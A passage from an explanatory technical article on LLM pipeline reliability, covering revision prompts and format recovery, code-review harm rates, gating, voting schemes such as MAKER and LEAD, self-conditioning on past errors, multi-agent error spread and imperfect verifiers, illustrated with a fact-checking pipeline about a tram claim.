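The content change covers only cases where a program could read both answers. It is the share of all cases that went from wrong to right minus the share that went from right to wrong. Format recovery is the share where the first answer was unreadable and the second was readable and right. Format loss is the share where the first answer was right and the second was unreadable.

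Chen, Qu and Wang applied this to five open models with 0.8 to 12 billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, revision seemed to raise the accuracy of the nine-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 by 14.5 points, of which 13.8 came from format recovery and 0.7 from changed answers. For the four-billion-parameter version, the entire 10.5-point gain came from format recovery. Across the 12 combinations of model and test where at least 5 percent of first answers were unreadable, format recovery typically contributed 5.5 points more than changed answers did.

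The same problem can make revision look harmful. In an early version of the experiment, the revision prompt invited the models to redo the whole solution, and many ran out of tokens before reaching the answer. The prompts also marked the answer's position with a placeholder, which some models copied instead of filling in. With these prompts, revision lowered the two-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MMLU by 5.3 points. With better prompts and a larger token limit, it raised accuracy by 8.0 points.

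Chen, Qu and Wang attribute almost all of these reversals to format, but that claim is too strong for the smallest models. Their figures imply that on ARC, a multiple-choice science test, the content change for the 0.8-billion-parameter model went from a gain of 4.4 points with the old prompts to a loss of 4.7 with the new ones. But the program that read the multiple-choice answers in the old version was unreliable, so the 4.4-point gain may be wrong.

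When revision makes an unreadable first answer readable, the model may also have changed its answer. To test this, the researchers kept the models' original reasoning, added a short request for the final answer, and used software that allowed only valid answers, such as the letters A to D. If revision mainly repaired the format, most of its apparent gain should disappear when every answer is readable. For the nine-billion-parameter model on MMLU, the gain fell from 14.5 to 5.3 points.

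This moved the total change 67 percent of the way to the measured content change. The median was 71 percent across the tests with many unreadable answers. The paper counts eight such tests, but only six in its table meet the stated threshold of 8 percent unreadable answers, and for those six the movement ranges from 55 to 85 percent. Format repair was therefore the main effect, but not the only one. Asking for a final answer could itself have prompted some new answers, so the test does not show exactly what the models had concluded in their original replies.

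Revision changed 4.5 to 19.9 percent of the readable answers from the models with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, and these changes lowered accuracy in five of six tests. But on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with short answers, changed answers raised the four-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 3.0 points. Two much larger models, Hy3 and Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B, seemed to gain 8.0 to 27.5 points on various tests with no net content change. These gains probably reflect the test's token limit more than any property of large models, because 22 to 49 percent of the two models' first answers were unreadable.

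If an answer is unreadable, asking for it again may work better than asking the model to reconsider. On one set of unreadable GSM8K replies, adding "Therefore, my final answer is" and letting the four-billion-parameter model continue produced the right answer 63.5 percent of the time, compared with 19.2 percent for two full rounds of revision. In the tram pipeline, restricting the nine original replies to the required format would do part of the third cleaning prompt's work before the vote, so that verdicts that would otherwise be unreadable could be counted.

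### What happens to correct code

Programs are useful for measuring harm because a test can show whether an edit broke something. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write solutions to 116 competition problems. Each model then reviewed both sets of solutions without running them and returned a final version of each program, either revised or unchanged.

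| Writer | Reviewer | Right before | Wrong programs fixed | Right programs broken | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 89.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 82.8% |

Review helped when the weaker model wrote the first program, but not when the stronger one did. Claude's own solutions contained only ten errors, and those were probably the hardest to find. In the cases Xiang and colleagues read closely, helpful reviews tended to repair one part of a program, while harmful ones often replaced a working method with a new one. The fixes included some format repair here too, as one of the 26 only removed formatting marks that had stopped the test software from reading the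 program.

GPT-5.5 broke 12 percent of Claude's correct programs and 7 percent of its own. The broken programs are too few to establish a difference, but the results fit a pattern in *CROCODIL* (2026), where four open models edited other models' code more heavily than their own in 14 of 16 pairings. Changing the prompt did not reliably reduce these edits. Training one of the models with a penalty for large edits roughly halved the size of its edits.

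Results are better for simpler programs. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) asked six current models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, whether short programs met their written requirements. The models wrongly rejected 10.6 percent of the correct programs when the prompt asked only for a verdict, and 16.0 percent when it also asked for an explanation and a fix.

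Farrag examined the rejected programs that had been labeled correct and found that many had real defects the tests had missed. The models' own objections often helped locate these defects. After Farrag corrected the labels, the rates of wrongful rejection fell to 3.7 and 5.9 percent. Anyone who measures a harm rate should therefore check the individual cases, since some apparent harm may be a repair scored as an error because the answer key is wrong.

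Of the fixes that the models proposed for programs that were still considered correct, 28.9 percent failed the tests or did not run. If a pipeline applied every proposed fix automatically, its harm rate would be about 5.9 percent of 28.9 percent, or 1.7 percent. The models caught more than 99 percent of the faulty programs, and 93.1 percent of their fixes passed the tests, which gives a recovery rate of about 92 percent. At these rates, the review would fix more programs than it broke unless more than about 98 percent were already right. This estimate is rough because it combines results from slightly different sets of programs. The faults were also planted in short functions with clear requirements, which makes them easier to find than most errors in an explanation.

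In Farrag's experiment, showing the models what a program returned for the examples in its requirement lowered wrongful rejections by only 1.5 points, and with the corrected labels the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The models could probably work out many of these results themselves. Evidence helps a cleaning step more when it contains something the model would otherwise have to guess.

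Rewriting for style is risky because the input may have no error to fix. In *When Modernization Breaks Working Code* (2026), five language models updated old PHP programs. Each caused between 122 and 215 failures in checks of the programs' behaviour, while Rector, a rule-based tool, caused 12. Rector may have changed less code, so the counts do not show how safe each edit was. The kind of edit seemed to matter more than its size, and many failures came from declarations the models added.

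### Choosing which outputs to revise

A designer can reduce harm by revising only the outputs that seem likely to be wrong. A rule that makes this choice is called a gate. If the gate sends a share t of wrong answers and a share f of right answers to the cleaning prompt, the break-even rule becomes

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × t × r − a × f × h.

In the example with 90 percent accuracy, cleaning every answer lost 1.5 points. Using a gate that sends 60 percent of the wrong answers and 10 percent of the right ones to the cleaning prompt would gain 1.35 points instead, if the recovery and harm rates stay the same for the selected answers. In this example, any gate that is more than 1.5 times as likely to select a wrong answer as a right one would produce a gain.

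Zhang trained gates to determine whether to revise the first answer, based only on features of that answer such as the model's confidence and whether the answer was readable. The gates run before revision, so they can also reduce the number of model calls.

| Model and test | First answer | Revise everything | Revise with a gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
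| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |

The gate helped Qwen2.5-7B a lot, made little difference for Llama-3.1-8B, and blocked all of the improvement for Qwen3-Coder-30B. A designer therefore has to compare a gate with both revising nothing and revising everything. The gain for Qwen2.5-7B was unusually large. In a separate comparison, the median gate beat the first answer by only 0.5 points on BoolQ, 0.3 on Corr2Cause and 0.1 on GSM8K.

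Zhang describes the gate results as exploratory. The surviving records do not show that every gate's settings were fixed before testing, or that the test questions were separate from those used to build the gate. Three results are also inconsistent, because the records show that the gate revised every answer, but its accuracy differs from that of revising every answer without a gate.

Chen, Qu and Wang found little benefit from gates once they set format effects aside. The smallest models often changed readable answers, but their confidence didn't predict reliably enough which changes would help. The larger models changed so few answers that even a perfect gate would have gained at most a few points. Only the nine-billion-parameter model on TriviaQA looked promising, and there a gate chosen in advance gained 0.5 points on new questions.

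A prompt ensemble could use its vote count as a gate and reconsider only the verdicts with close votes. Suppose the verdict is right on 60 percent of claims with a five-to-four vote and on 97 percent with a unanimous vote. If reconsidering corrects 30 percent of wrong verdicts (the recovery rate) and overturns 5 percent of right ones (the harm rate), it would raise accuracy by nine points on the close votes and lower it by about four on the unanimous ones. The recovery rate may be lower on close votes because those claims are harder, so the designer would have to measure it on claims that have already been checked.

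### Cleaning before or after the vote

The harness could clean each of the nine outputs before the vote, or only the winner after it. Cleaning before the vote has two advantages. The individual outputs are less accurate than the winner, so there are more errors to fix, and the other votes can outweigh an answer that cleaning has damaged. But it takes nine cleaning calls instead of one.

The table compares the designs for a two-option verdict, using the same 30 percent recovery rate and 5 percent harm rate. In the first results column, every call has a 70 percent chance of being right on every question. The second uses the earlier mixture, where that chance is 90 percent on easy questions (six in ten) and 40 percent on hard ones. In both columns, all calls are independent of each other on any given question.

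| Design | Calls | Equal difficulty | Easy and hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote over 9 | 9 | 90.1% | 70.6% |
| Vote over 9, then clean the winner | 10 | 88.6% | 75.9% |
| Clean all 9, then vote | 18 | 95.5% | 85.7% |
| Vote over 17 | 17 | 96.0% | 68.0% |

When all questions are equally difficult, cleaning answers before the vote is no better than using a similar number of calls for extra votes. When easy and hard questions are mixed, cleaning is much better, because it raises the chance of a right answer on the hard questions from 40 to 56 percent. The majority on those questions is then more likely to be right than wrong, which extra votes cannot achieve. But if cleaning corrects fewer than 20 percent of the wrong answers to hard questions, most of the cleaned answers are still wrong, and the majority usually is too.

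*Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) tested cleaning solutions to mathematics problems before voting on them. A model wrote eight solutions to each problem. In each of four rounds, it then continued or rewrote every solution, criticized it and corrected it. A plurality vote after the last round selected the final answer.

| Model | Vote over 8, MATH-500 | Clean 8, then vote | Vote over 8, AMC | Clean 8, then vote |
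|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 29.4% | 58.0% | 17.5% | 32.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.8% | 56.2% | 22.5% | 32.5% |
| Ministral-8B | 59.2% | 65.8% | 27.5% | 42.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.0% | 81.6% | 60.0% | 67.5% |

Some individual corrections improved a solution and others made it worse. Bilal and colleagues conclude that the vote suppressed isolated mistakes while keeping improvements that several solutions shared. More rounds did not always help. With eight solutions, Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on AMC fell from 32.5 percent after four rounds to 27.5 percent after five.

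Four rounds of three calls for each of eight solutions add 96 calls to the original eight, and Bilal and colleagues did not compare the result with a vote that used the same amount of computation. Most of the largest gain came from repeated rewriting rather than criticism, since Qwen2.5-1.5B still scored 55.6 percent on MATH-500 when the researchers removed the critique step. The experiment also does not show that cleaning before the vote works better than cleaning after it, because none of the other designs tested cleaned only the winning solution.

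For the tram pipeline, whether to clean before or after the vote depends on the kind of error. A missed parking charge affects the verdict, so a check for it belongs before the vote, where one bad correction affects only one of nine votes. A misquoted figure matters only in the delivered output, so correcting it after the vote avoids eight unnecessary calls. The harness can also copy the verdict from the vote into the final output, so that a prompt that tidies the explanation cannot change the verdict. If the cleaned explanation then contradicts the verdict, the harness should send the case to a person.

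## How errors travel through a chain

After the vote, the harness picks an output and sends it through three more calls. Each call may correct a mistake in that output, leave it in or add to it.

### The product rule

If the steps of a chain make mistakes independently, and each of s steps is right with probability p, the chance that the whole chain runs without a mistake is

pˢ.

The chance that a chain finishes without a mistake is the product of the chances that each step is correct. A chain of three cleaning prompts, each correct 95 percent of the time, finishes without a mistake 86 percent of the time. A chain of 100 steps, each correct 99 percent of the time, does so only 37 percent of the time.

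A chain is as likely to fail as to succeed when pˢ = 0.5, which gives a length of s = ln(0.5) / ln(p).

| Accuracy of one step | Steps with an even chance of success |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out an encouraging consequence of the formula. Raising per-step accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent makes the feasible chain ten times as long, even though the gain looks small on a test of single questions.

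People often apply the same rule to single tokens and conclude that long texts must go wrong. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) object in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that most tokens are nearly certain given the words around them, and that only 5 to 10 percent depend on distant context. But uneven error rates alone do not make a chain safer. If five steps have an error rate of 10 percent and 95 steps have one of 0.1 percent, the chain succeeds 54 percent of the time, slightly less often than 100 equal steps with the same average error rate. Arbuzov and colleagues' optimism also depends on the hypothesis that the number of difficult tokens grows more slowly than the text. Nobody has yet measured both this growth and the error rates on the same benchmark.

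The product rule also assumes that no later step repairs an earlier mistake, meaning that the recovery rate is zero. With a harm rate of 5 percent per step and no recovery, an output that starts out right has a 36 percent chance of being right after 20 steps. With the 30 percent recovery rate used earlier, that chance would level off at about 86 percent.

### One wrong quotation in three chains

Suppose the vote on the tram claim correctly returns "unsupported", but the chosen output misquotes the report's figure for the fall in traffic as 18 percent instead of 8. The three cleaning prompts could then do any of the following.

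| Cleaning prompt | Error absorbed | Error passed on | Error made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the quotations | Restores "8 percent" from the report | Misses the extra digit | Misses the extra digit |
| Check the explanation | Finds nothing to change | Leaves "18 percent" alone | Changes "a small fall" to "a large fall" to match the quotation |
| Fix the format | Enters 8 in the output | Enters 18 in the output | Enters 18 and "large fall" in the output |

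In the last column, the explanation contradicted the quotation until the second prompt made the two agree. A check for contradictions could have found the problem only before that prompt ran.

An error can also disappear without being corrected, for example if the final format has no field for the incorrect figure. *From Logs to Faults* (2026) tested pipelines that look up documents before answering, using only questions that the pipeline had previously handled without a fault. It altered the input or output of one stage while the pipeline was running, and some of the alterations had no visible effect.

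This method, fault injection, is useful for errors that are too rare or too risky to wait for. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of faulty messages between agents, lists several recent tools for it, including AgentChaos, which alters a model's replies. For the tram pipeline, a designer could change one figure in each of 200 correct outputs, run the cleaning prompts and count how many wrong figures reach the end. The share that do not would be the chain's recovery rate for that kind of error.

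According to *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (2026), recovery from an error depends on whether later steps can work out the damaged content again. The quotation check can do this because it receives the report, but a formatting prompt that receives only the explanation cannot.

Missing content is easier to handle than wrong content, because a program can detect an empty quotation and call the model again, whereas a wrong figure such as "18 percent" looks like any other. It can therefore make sense to discard a doubtful output and treat it as missing. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026), in *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, developed a theory of agent networks in which an agent may return nothing but never returns anything false. In such a network, other checks can fill many of the gaps. For example, if a test passes only when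 four steps of a proof are all valid, one pass confirms all four, even if the agents assigned to two of them timed out. The theory does not cover agents that are confidently wrong.

### MAKER: a vote at every step

The best-known demonstration of a long chain without errors uses this idea. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had language models solve the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg for intermediate stops and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and the test allowed no errors. A model that got each move right 99 percent of the time would have a 0.004 percent chance of getting even the first 1,000 moves right.

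Their system, MAKER, handles each move as follows:

1. The harness sends a prompt with the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model returns one move and the new position.
2. The harness discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or breaks the required format, and makes another call instead.
3. Each remaining reply is a vote. Two votes count as the same only if both the move and the new position match exactly. Voting continues until one answer is k votes ahead of every other.
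4. The harness puts the winning move and position into the prompt for the next step.

The chance of success follows from a short argument. Assume that each vote is right with probability p, that the votes are independent, and that all wrong votes name the same answer, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k votes ahead. If it contains w wrong votes, it contains w + k right ones, so its probability is

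p^(w + k) × (1 − p)^w.

Now turn every right vote into a wrong one and every wrong vote into a right one. The wrong answer then wins by k votes, and this mirror-image sequence has probability

(1 − p)^(w + k) × p^w.

Dividing the mirror image by the original gives ((1 − p)/p)^k, whatever the value of w. A win for the wrong answer is therefore ((1 − p)/p)^k times as likely as a win for the right one. One of them must eventually win, so the right answer wins with probability

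1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k),

and all s steps succeed with probability

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s).

For the 20-disk puzzle and p = 0.99, this gives:

| Required lead, k | Chance that a step goes wrong | Chance of an error-free run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Raising the required lead, k, from 3 votes to 4 increases the average number of votes per step only from about 3.1 to 4.1. At this accuracy, each additional vote of required lead makes it feasible to run a chain about 99 times as long.

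The calculation also shows why MAKER gives each call a single step. If one call made 1,000 moves, two calls would agree only if all 1,000 matched, and most votes would be useless. A run with a 90 percent chance of success would then cost more than 10,000 times as much, according to Meyerson and colleagues' formula.

The full run used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without extended reasoning, with k set to 3. The model's error rate on replies of normal length was around one in 1,000. At that rate, the formula gives a 99.9 percent chance of completing the whole run without an error. MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. Nearly all the steps took only a few votes to settle, but one took 18. In the wrong replies that the paper prints for that step, the model read a list of disks from the wrong end and mistook the bottom disk for the top one.

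The prompt gave the model a procedure for solving the puzzle. The model had to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise on every other turn, and make the only other legal move on the turns in between. No call had to plan, and a few lines of ordinary code could have solved the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues chose the puzzle to test whether models can carry out a known plan reliably. The prompts for the tram claim cannot include such a procedure, because deciding whether the parking charge matters takes judgment.

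Discarding malformed replies affected shared errors more than average accuracy. Meyerson and colleagues compared discarding with a program that repaired common formatting mistakes and kept the answer, and counted the steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. If errors had been independent, the whole run would have had at most one or two such steps. There were many more when long replies were allowed, and more with repairing than with discarding. The average error rate hardly changed because few replies were long or malformed, but the errors in those replies tended to fall on the same steps, where a vote is least able to correct them.

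This seems to conflict with Chen, Qu and Wang's finding that unreadable replies often contain the right answer, but both can be true. In MAKER, even replies of more than 700 tokens were right about 90 percent of the time, though that is far below the usual 99.9 percent. If one of the tram pipeline's original nine replies is malformed, that is a reason to make a new call, which costs little, instead of repairing the reply. Software that forces every reply into a valid format would hide this warning sign.

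### LEAD: when the vote confirms a mistake

MAKER's formula uses a single value of p, the accuracy per step, for the whole chain. Suppose a chain has 194 steps with an accuracy of 99.9 percent and one step with an accuracy of 40 percent. The average is 99.6 percent, for which the formula with k = 3 predicts almost certain success. But the vote gets the difficult step right only 23 percent of the time, so the whole chain can do no better. Raising k to 10 lowers this to 2 percent, because extra votes reduce accuracy on steps where a wrong answer is more likely than the right one.

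In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found steps like this in another puzzle, Checkers Jumping. A row holds n red checkers on the left and n blue ones on the right, with an empty cell between them. The aim is to swap the two sides. Checkers can only move forward, by sliding into the empty cell or jumping over one checker of the other colour. The swap takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. As in MAKER, the prompt supplied the strategy.

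The models made almost no errors on most steps, but on a few steps o4-mini was wrong more than half the time once n reached 12, as was GPT-5.2 at n = 15. When they erred, the models had usually chosen the right move but copied the new position incorrectly. In the examples that Pushkin and Abbé examined, o4-mini left a checker out of a long row of red ones, and GPT-5.2 added one to a long row of blue ones.

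Their method, LEAD, lets the model see a little more of the chain:

1. For each step, the harness first collects several independent one-step answers, usually n of them. If they all agree, it accepts the answer.
2. If they disagree, it asks the model for the next eight moves, starting once from the current position and once from the position before it.
3. A sequence that starts from the earlier position counts only if it repeats the move already made. Each valid sequence gives one vote for the next move, and voting continues until one answer leads by three.

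A model can be much more accurate on a hard step if it starts earlier in the sequence. On GPT-5.2's hardest step at n = 15, the model was right 50 percent of the time when its sequence began with that step, 74 percent when it began one step earlier, and 100 percent when it began two steps earlier.

The table shows the percentage of runs that solved the whole puzzle.

| Model | n | Moves | One step per call | With voting | LEAD |
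|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3-235B | 14 | 224 | 0% | 100% | 84% |
| Qwen3-235B | 15 | 255 | 0% | 94% | 96% |
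| Qwen3-235B | 16 | 288 | 0% | 0% | 60% |

Length alone explains little of GPT-5.2's results. With voting, it solved none of the puzzles with 255 moves but 96 percent of those with 288. Under the product rule, success would fall steadily as the chain grew. Success here depends on whether a puzzle contains a step on which the model usually gives the same wrong answer.

LEAD's advantage came from the combination of its parts. At n = 13, o4-mini solved 76 percent of puzzles with the full method, 28 percent when the sequences did not extend past the next move, and none when the harness looked ahead without combining different starting points. At n = 12, LEAD used 5.6 million tokens per attempt with o4-mini, compared with 1.3 million for voting. LEAD can also fail if the first answers all agree on a mistake. To avoid this, Pushkin and Abbé raised the number of first answers to 70 for GPT-5.2 at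 n = 17 and Qwen3 at n = 16, so those two results come from a modified version.

Unlike MAKER, the version with voting did not discard suspicious replies, so the comparison does not show that MAKER would fail on this puzzle. Pushkin and Abbé consider it unclear whether discarding such replies would catch consistent errors. It would probably catch the errors they describe. MAKER's program rejected any position that did not contain each of the 20 disks exactly once. A similar program for Checkers Jumping could count the checkers and reject every board with one missing or one too many, leaving mostly correct votes.

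The tram claim has no equivalent of counting checkers, because outputs that overlook the parking charge look normal. LEAD suggests changing where the model starts. For example, one call could list the causes of the fall in traffic before it sees the claim. Pushkin and Abbé also found that different models had trouble with mostly different steps, so adding a second model might help, although they did not test this.

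### When a model sees its own errors

In MAKER, a call receives only the previous move and the current position. Many other chains keep the whole conversation in the prompt, so any earlier mistakes stay in the model's input. Sinha and colleagues studied this effect with a simple addition task. They gave models a list pairing five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn gave the model one word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total.

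All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99 percent per turn, that would have taken 69 turns.

The researchers scored each turn separately, counting an addition as right if the model added the correct number to its own previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy by this measure still fell over time, so the models were making new mistakes more often as well as carrying old ones forward.

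To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the earlier answers in the conversation with artificial ones, controlled how many were wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. With a fully correct history, models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect, so the conversation's length was not a problem for them. Their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will also continue a pattern of errors. Larger models coped better with long conversations but were no less affected by errors in them.

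Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Many current models reason by default, so self-conditioning may be a smaller problem than it was in 2025. However, this evidence comes from one family of models on one artificial task.

Sinha and colleagues found some evidence of similar behaviour in more realistic work. They read annotated records of failed runs from three tests of AI agents and judged that some of the failures resembled self-conditioning: about 20 percent on GAIA (general research questions), 48 percent on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based simulation) and 33 percent on WebShop (online shopping). In one shopping run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These percentages are rough because it is often unclear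 which step was the mistake, and an agent may repeat itself for other reasons.

Telling the model to check its earlier total before each addition did not solve the problem. It helped the Gemma 3 models at first, but the checks made the conversation longer, and accuracy later collapsed as the models ran out of context space. The reasoning Qwen3 models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check. Keeping only the most recent turns in the prompt worked better. This is possible when the latest total contains everything the next step needs. In the tram pipeline, the harness can likewise send each cleaning prompt the report and the current version of the output, and leave out earlier versions.

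### How the structure of a system affects errors

Errors can spread further when several agents read one another's outputs. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models this process in the same way as the spread of a disease. An error initially grows if

β × ρ(A) > δ.

Here β is the rate at which an agent adopts an error from another agent it reads, and δ is the rate at which an agent gets rid of one. The table A records which agents read which others, and its largest eigenvalue, ρ(A), measures how strongly the connections reinforce one another. In a group where everyone reads everyone else, ρ(A) is the number of agents minus one. If β is 0.1 and δ is 0.25, an error dies out between two agents but grows among four. In a one-way chain like the three cleaning prompts, ρ(A) is zero because no output returns to an earlier step. An error can still reach the end of the chain, but it cannot reinforce itself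 in a loop.

The model closely matched the spread of errors in the paper's experiments. Errors quickly reached almost every agent when a central agent relayed the messages, but spread more slowly in a decentralized group.

By contrast, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, seem to have found that fewer errors spread under a central coordinator. This is probably because their coordinator compared the agents' work before combining it. A central agent can pass an error on to everyone or stop it, depending on whether it checks what it receives.

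Kim and colleagues tested five structures with models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, software repair and planning in the game Minecraft. They gave each structure the same total budget of reasoning tokens. The last column below is calculated from the share of tasks solved.

| Structure | Error amplification | Tasks solved | Failures relative to one agent |
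|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Coordinator checks and combines the work | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |
| Coordinator, and agents also exchange messages | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
| Agents debate without a coordinator | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Agents work separately, outputs joined together | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |

Kim and colleagues estimated the figure of 17.2 from the tokens in the agents' records, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause. It does not mean that separate agents fail 17 times as often as a single agent. They failed on only 18 percent more tasks. The debating agents had a higher amplification figure than those with a coordinator, but they solved slightly more tasks.

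Amplification did not significantly predict success in a statistical model of all 260 combinations of structure, language model and task set once other features were included. This is weak evidence that amplification is unimportant, because each of the five structures has a single amplification figure for all tasks. The analysis can therefore hardly separate amplification's effect from other differences between the structures, such as the number of messages.

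Structures in which agents or a coordinator checked the work made 22.7 percent fewer factual errors on average than a single agent, while agents working separately made 4.6 percent more. A coordinator was especially good at preventing omissions. With a coordinator, agents failed to use previously established information in 8.3 percent of cases, compared with 15.8 to 25.2 percent for a single agent. But when agents with a coordinator could also message each other directly, the rate of numerical errors rose to 26.4 percent, above the single agent's 20.9 to 24.1 percent, because agents passed rounding errors to one another.

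The type of task mattered more than any of these differences. On financial analysis, where agents could research separate topics in parallel, all the multi-agent structures beat a single agent, by 57 to 81 percent. On Minecraft planning, where each action depends on the previous ones, they all did worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70 percent. Kim and colleagues attribute the losses partly to agents using their limited tokens on messages about steps that one agent could have done alone.

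The worst structure in the table joined the agents' outputs without comparing them, so its results do not apply directly to the tram pipeline, which takes a vote. The pipeline's quotations and explanations may still be vulnerable to the same errors, because the vote does not compare them.

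## Checking steps inside the chain

Unlike a cleaning prompt, a verifier only accepts or rejects an output, so it cannot damage a correct one. If it rejects a good output, the harness repeats the call, which costs a little money. Accepting a bad output is worse, because the next step builds on the mistake.

### What a check adds to a vote

The alternative to checking each step is to vote on each step, as MAKER did. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, worked out how many votes this takes. If a chain of n steps may fail with probability at most δ, each step may fail with a probability of only about δ/n. The chance of a wrong majority falls exponentially as votes are added, so the votes needed per step grow with the logarithm of n. When there is one possible wrong answer, and the right answer is more probable by γ, it is enough to take

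2 × ln(n/δ) / γ²

votes at each step.

Zhao and colleagues also proved that no way of counting votes avoids this growth in the worst case. Their proof uses a maze-like task in which the model picks the right branch at each junction somewhat more often than the wrong one. The junctions beyond a wrong turn look exactly like those on the right path, so later answers contain no sign of the mistake. Many real chains are easier because an early mistake often leads to a visible contradiction later.

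A verifier can detect when a step's output is wrong. With a perfect verifier, the harness repeats each step until the verifier accepts the output. If each call is wrong with probability ε, each step takes an average of 1/(1 − ε) calls and the same number of checks, regardless of the chain's length. The table compares this method with voting for a model that is right 70 percent of the time, when the whole chain may fail at most 10 percent of the time. Voting follows MAKER's rule that one answer must lead by a set number of votes.

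| Steps in the chain | Required lead | Votes per step | Calls per step with a perfect check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6 | 14.8 | 1.4, plus 1.4 checks |
| 1,600 | 12 | 30.0 | 1.4, plus 1.4 checks |
| 160,000 | 17 | 42.5 | 1.4, plus 1.4 checks |

A check can also help where voting makes errors more likely. If a model is wrong 60 percent of the time on a step with two possible answers, a majority vote over nine calls is wrong 73 percent of the time, but a perfect verifier would find the right answer after 2.5 calls on average. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that in a published collection of 10,000 answers by Llama-3-8B to each of 128 MATH problems, 98 percent of the problems had at least one right answer, but the majority vote was right on only about 43 percent.

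### The error an imperfect check leaves

Real verifiers make mistakes in both directions. Suppose a step's output is wrong 5 percent of the time, and the verifier accepts 30 percent of wrong outputs and rejects 5 percent of right ones. Each attempt then ends in one of three ways:

| Outcome | Calculation | Share of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Right and accepted | 0.95 × 0.95 | 90.25% |
| Wrong and accepted | 0.05 × 0.30 | 1.50% |
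| Rejected | The rest | 8.25% |

The harness retries after every rejection, so only accepted outputs enter the chain. Of these, 1.50 / (90.25 + 1.50), or 1.6 percent, are wrong. A 16-step chain then fails 23 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent without checks. Each step takes 1.09 attempts on average, so the chain needs about 17 calls and 17 checks instead of 16 calls.

In general, if the verifier accepts a share a of wrong outputs and rejects a share b of right ones, the share q of accepted outputs that are wrong follows from

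q / (1 − q) = ε / (1 − ε) × a / (1 − b).

The last factor is 0.32 in the example, so the check reduces the odds of an error to about a third of their previous value. A check only helps if the verifier accepts wrong outputs less often than right ones. In a long chain, a stricter verifier is often worth the extra attempts. One that accepted 10 percent of wrong outputs and rejected 30 percent of right ones would lower the failure rate from 23 to 11 percent and raise the number of attempts per step from 1.09 to 1.49.

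This calculation assumes that a rejection leads to another attempt. Iyengar analysed an agent that repaired 32.5 percent of a set of software faults with one attempt at each. Discarding the repairs that a model verifier scored below 50 percent lowered this to 25.1 percent, because some of the discarded repairs were correct and the agent had no further attempt to replace them.

It also assumes that every step is equally difficult, but Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra's error rate varied sharply from step to step. On a step where the model is wrong 60 percent of the time, the verifier in the example would leave an error rate of 32 percent. That is much better than the 73 percent from a vote over nine calls, but a single step like this would still account for most of the chain's failures. The verifier may also make more mistakes on such a step if whatever makes the step hard to do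 also makes it hard to check.

### Repeating the same check

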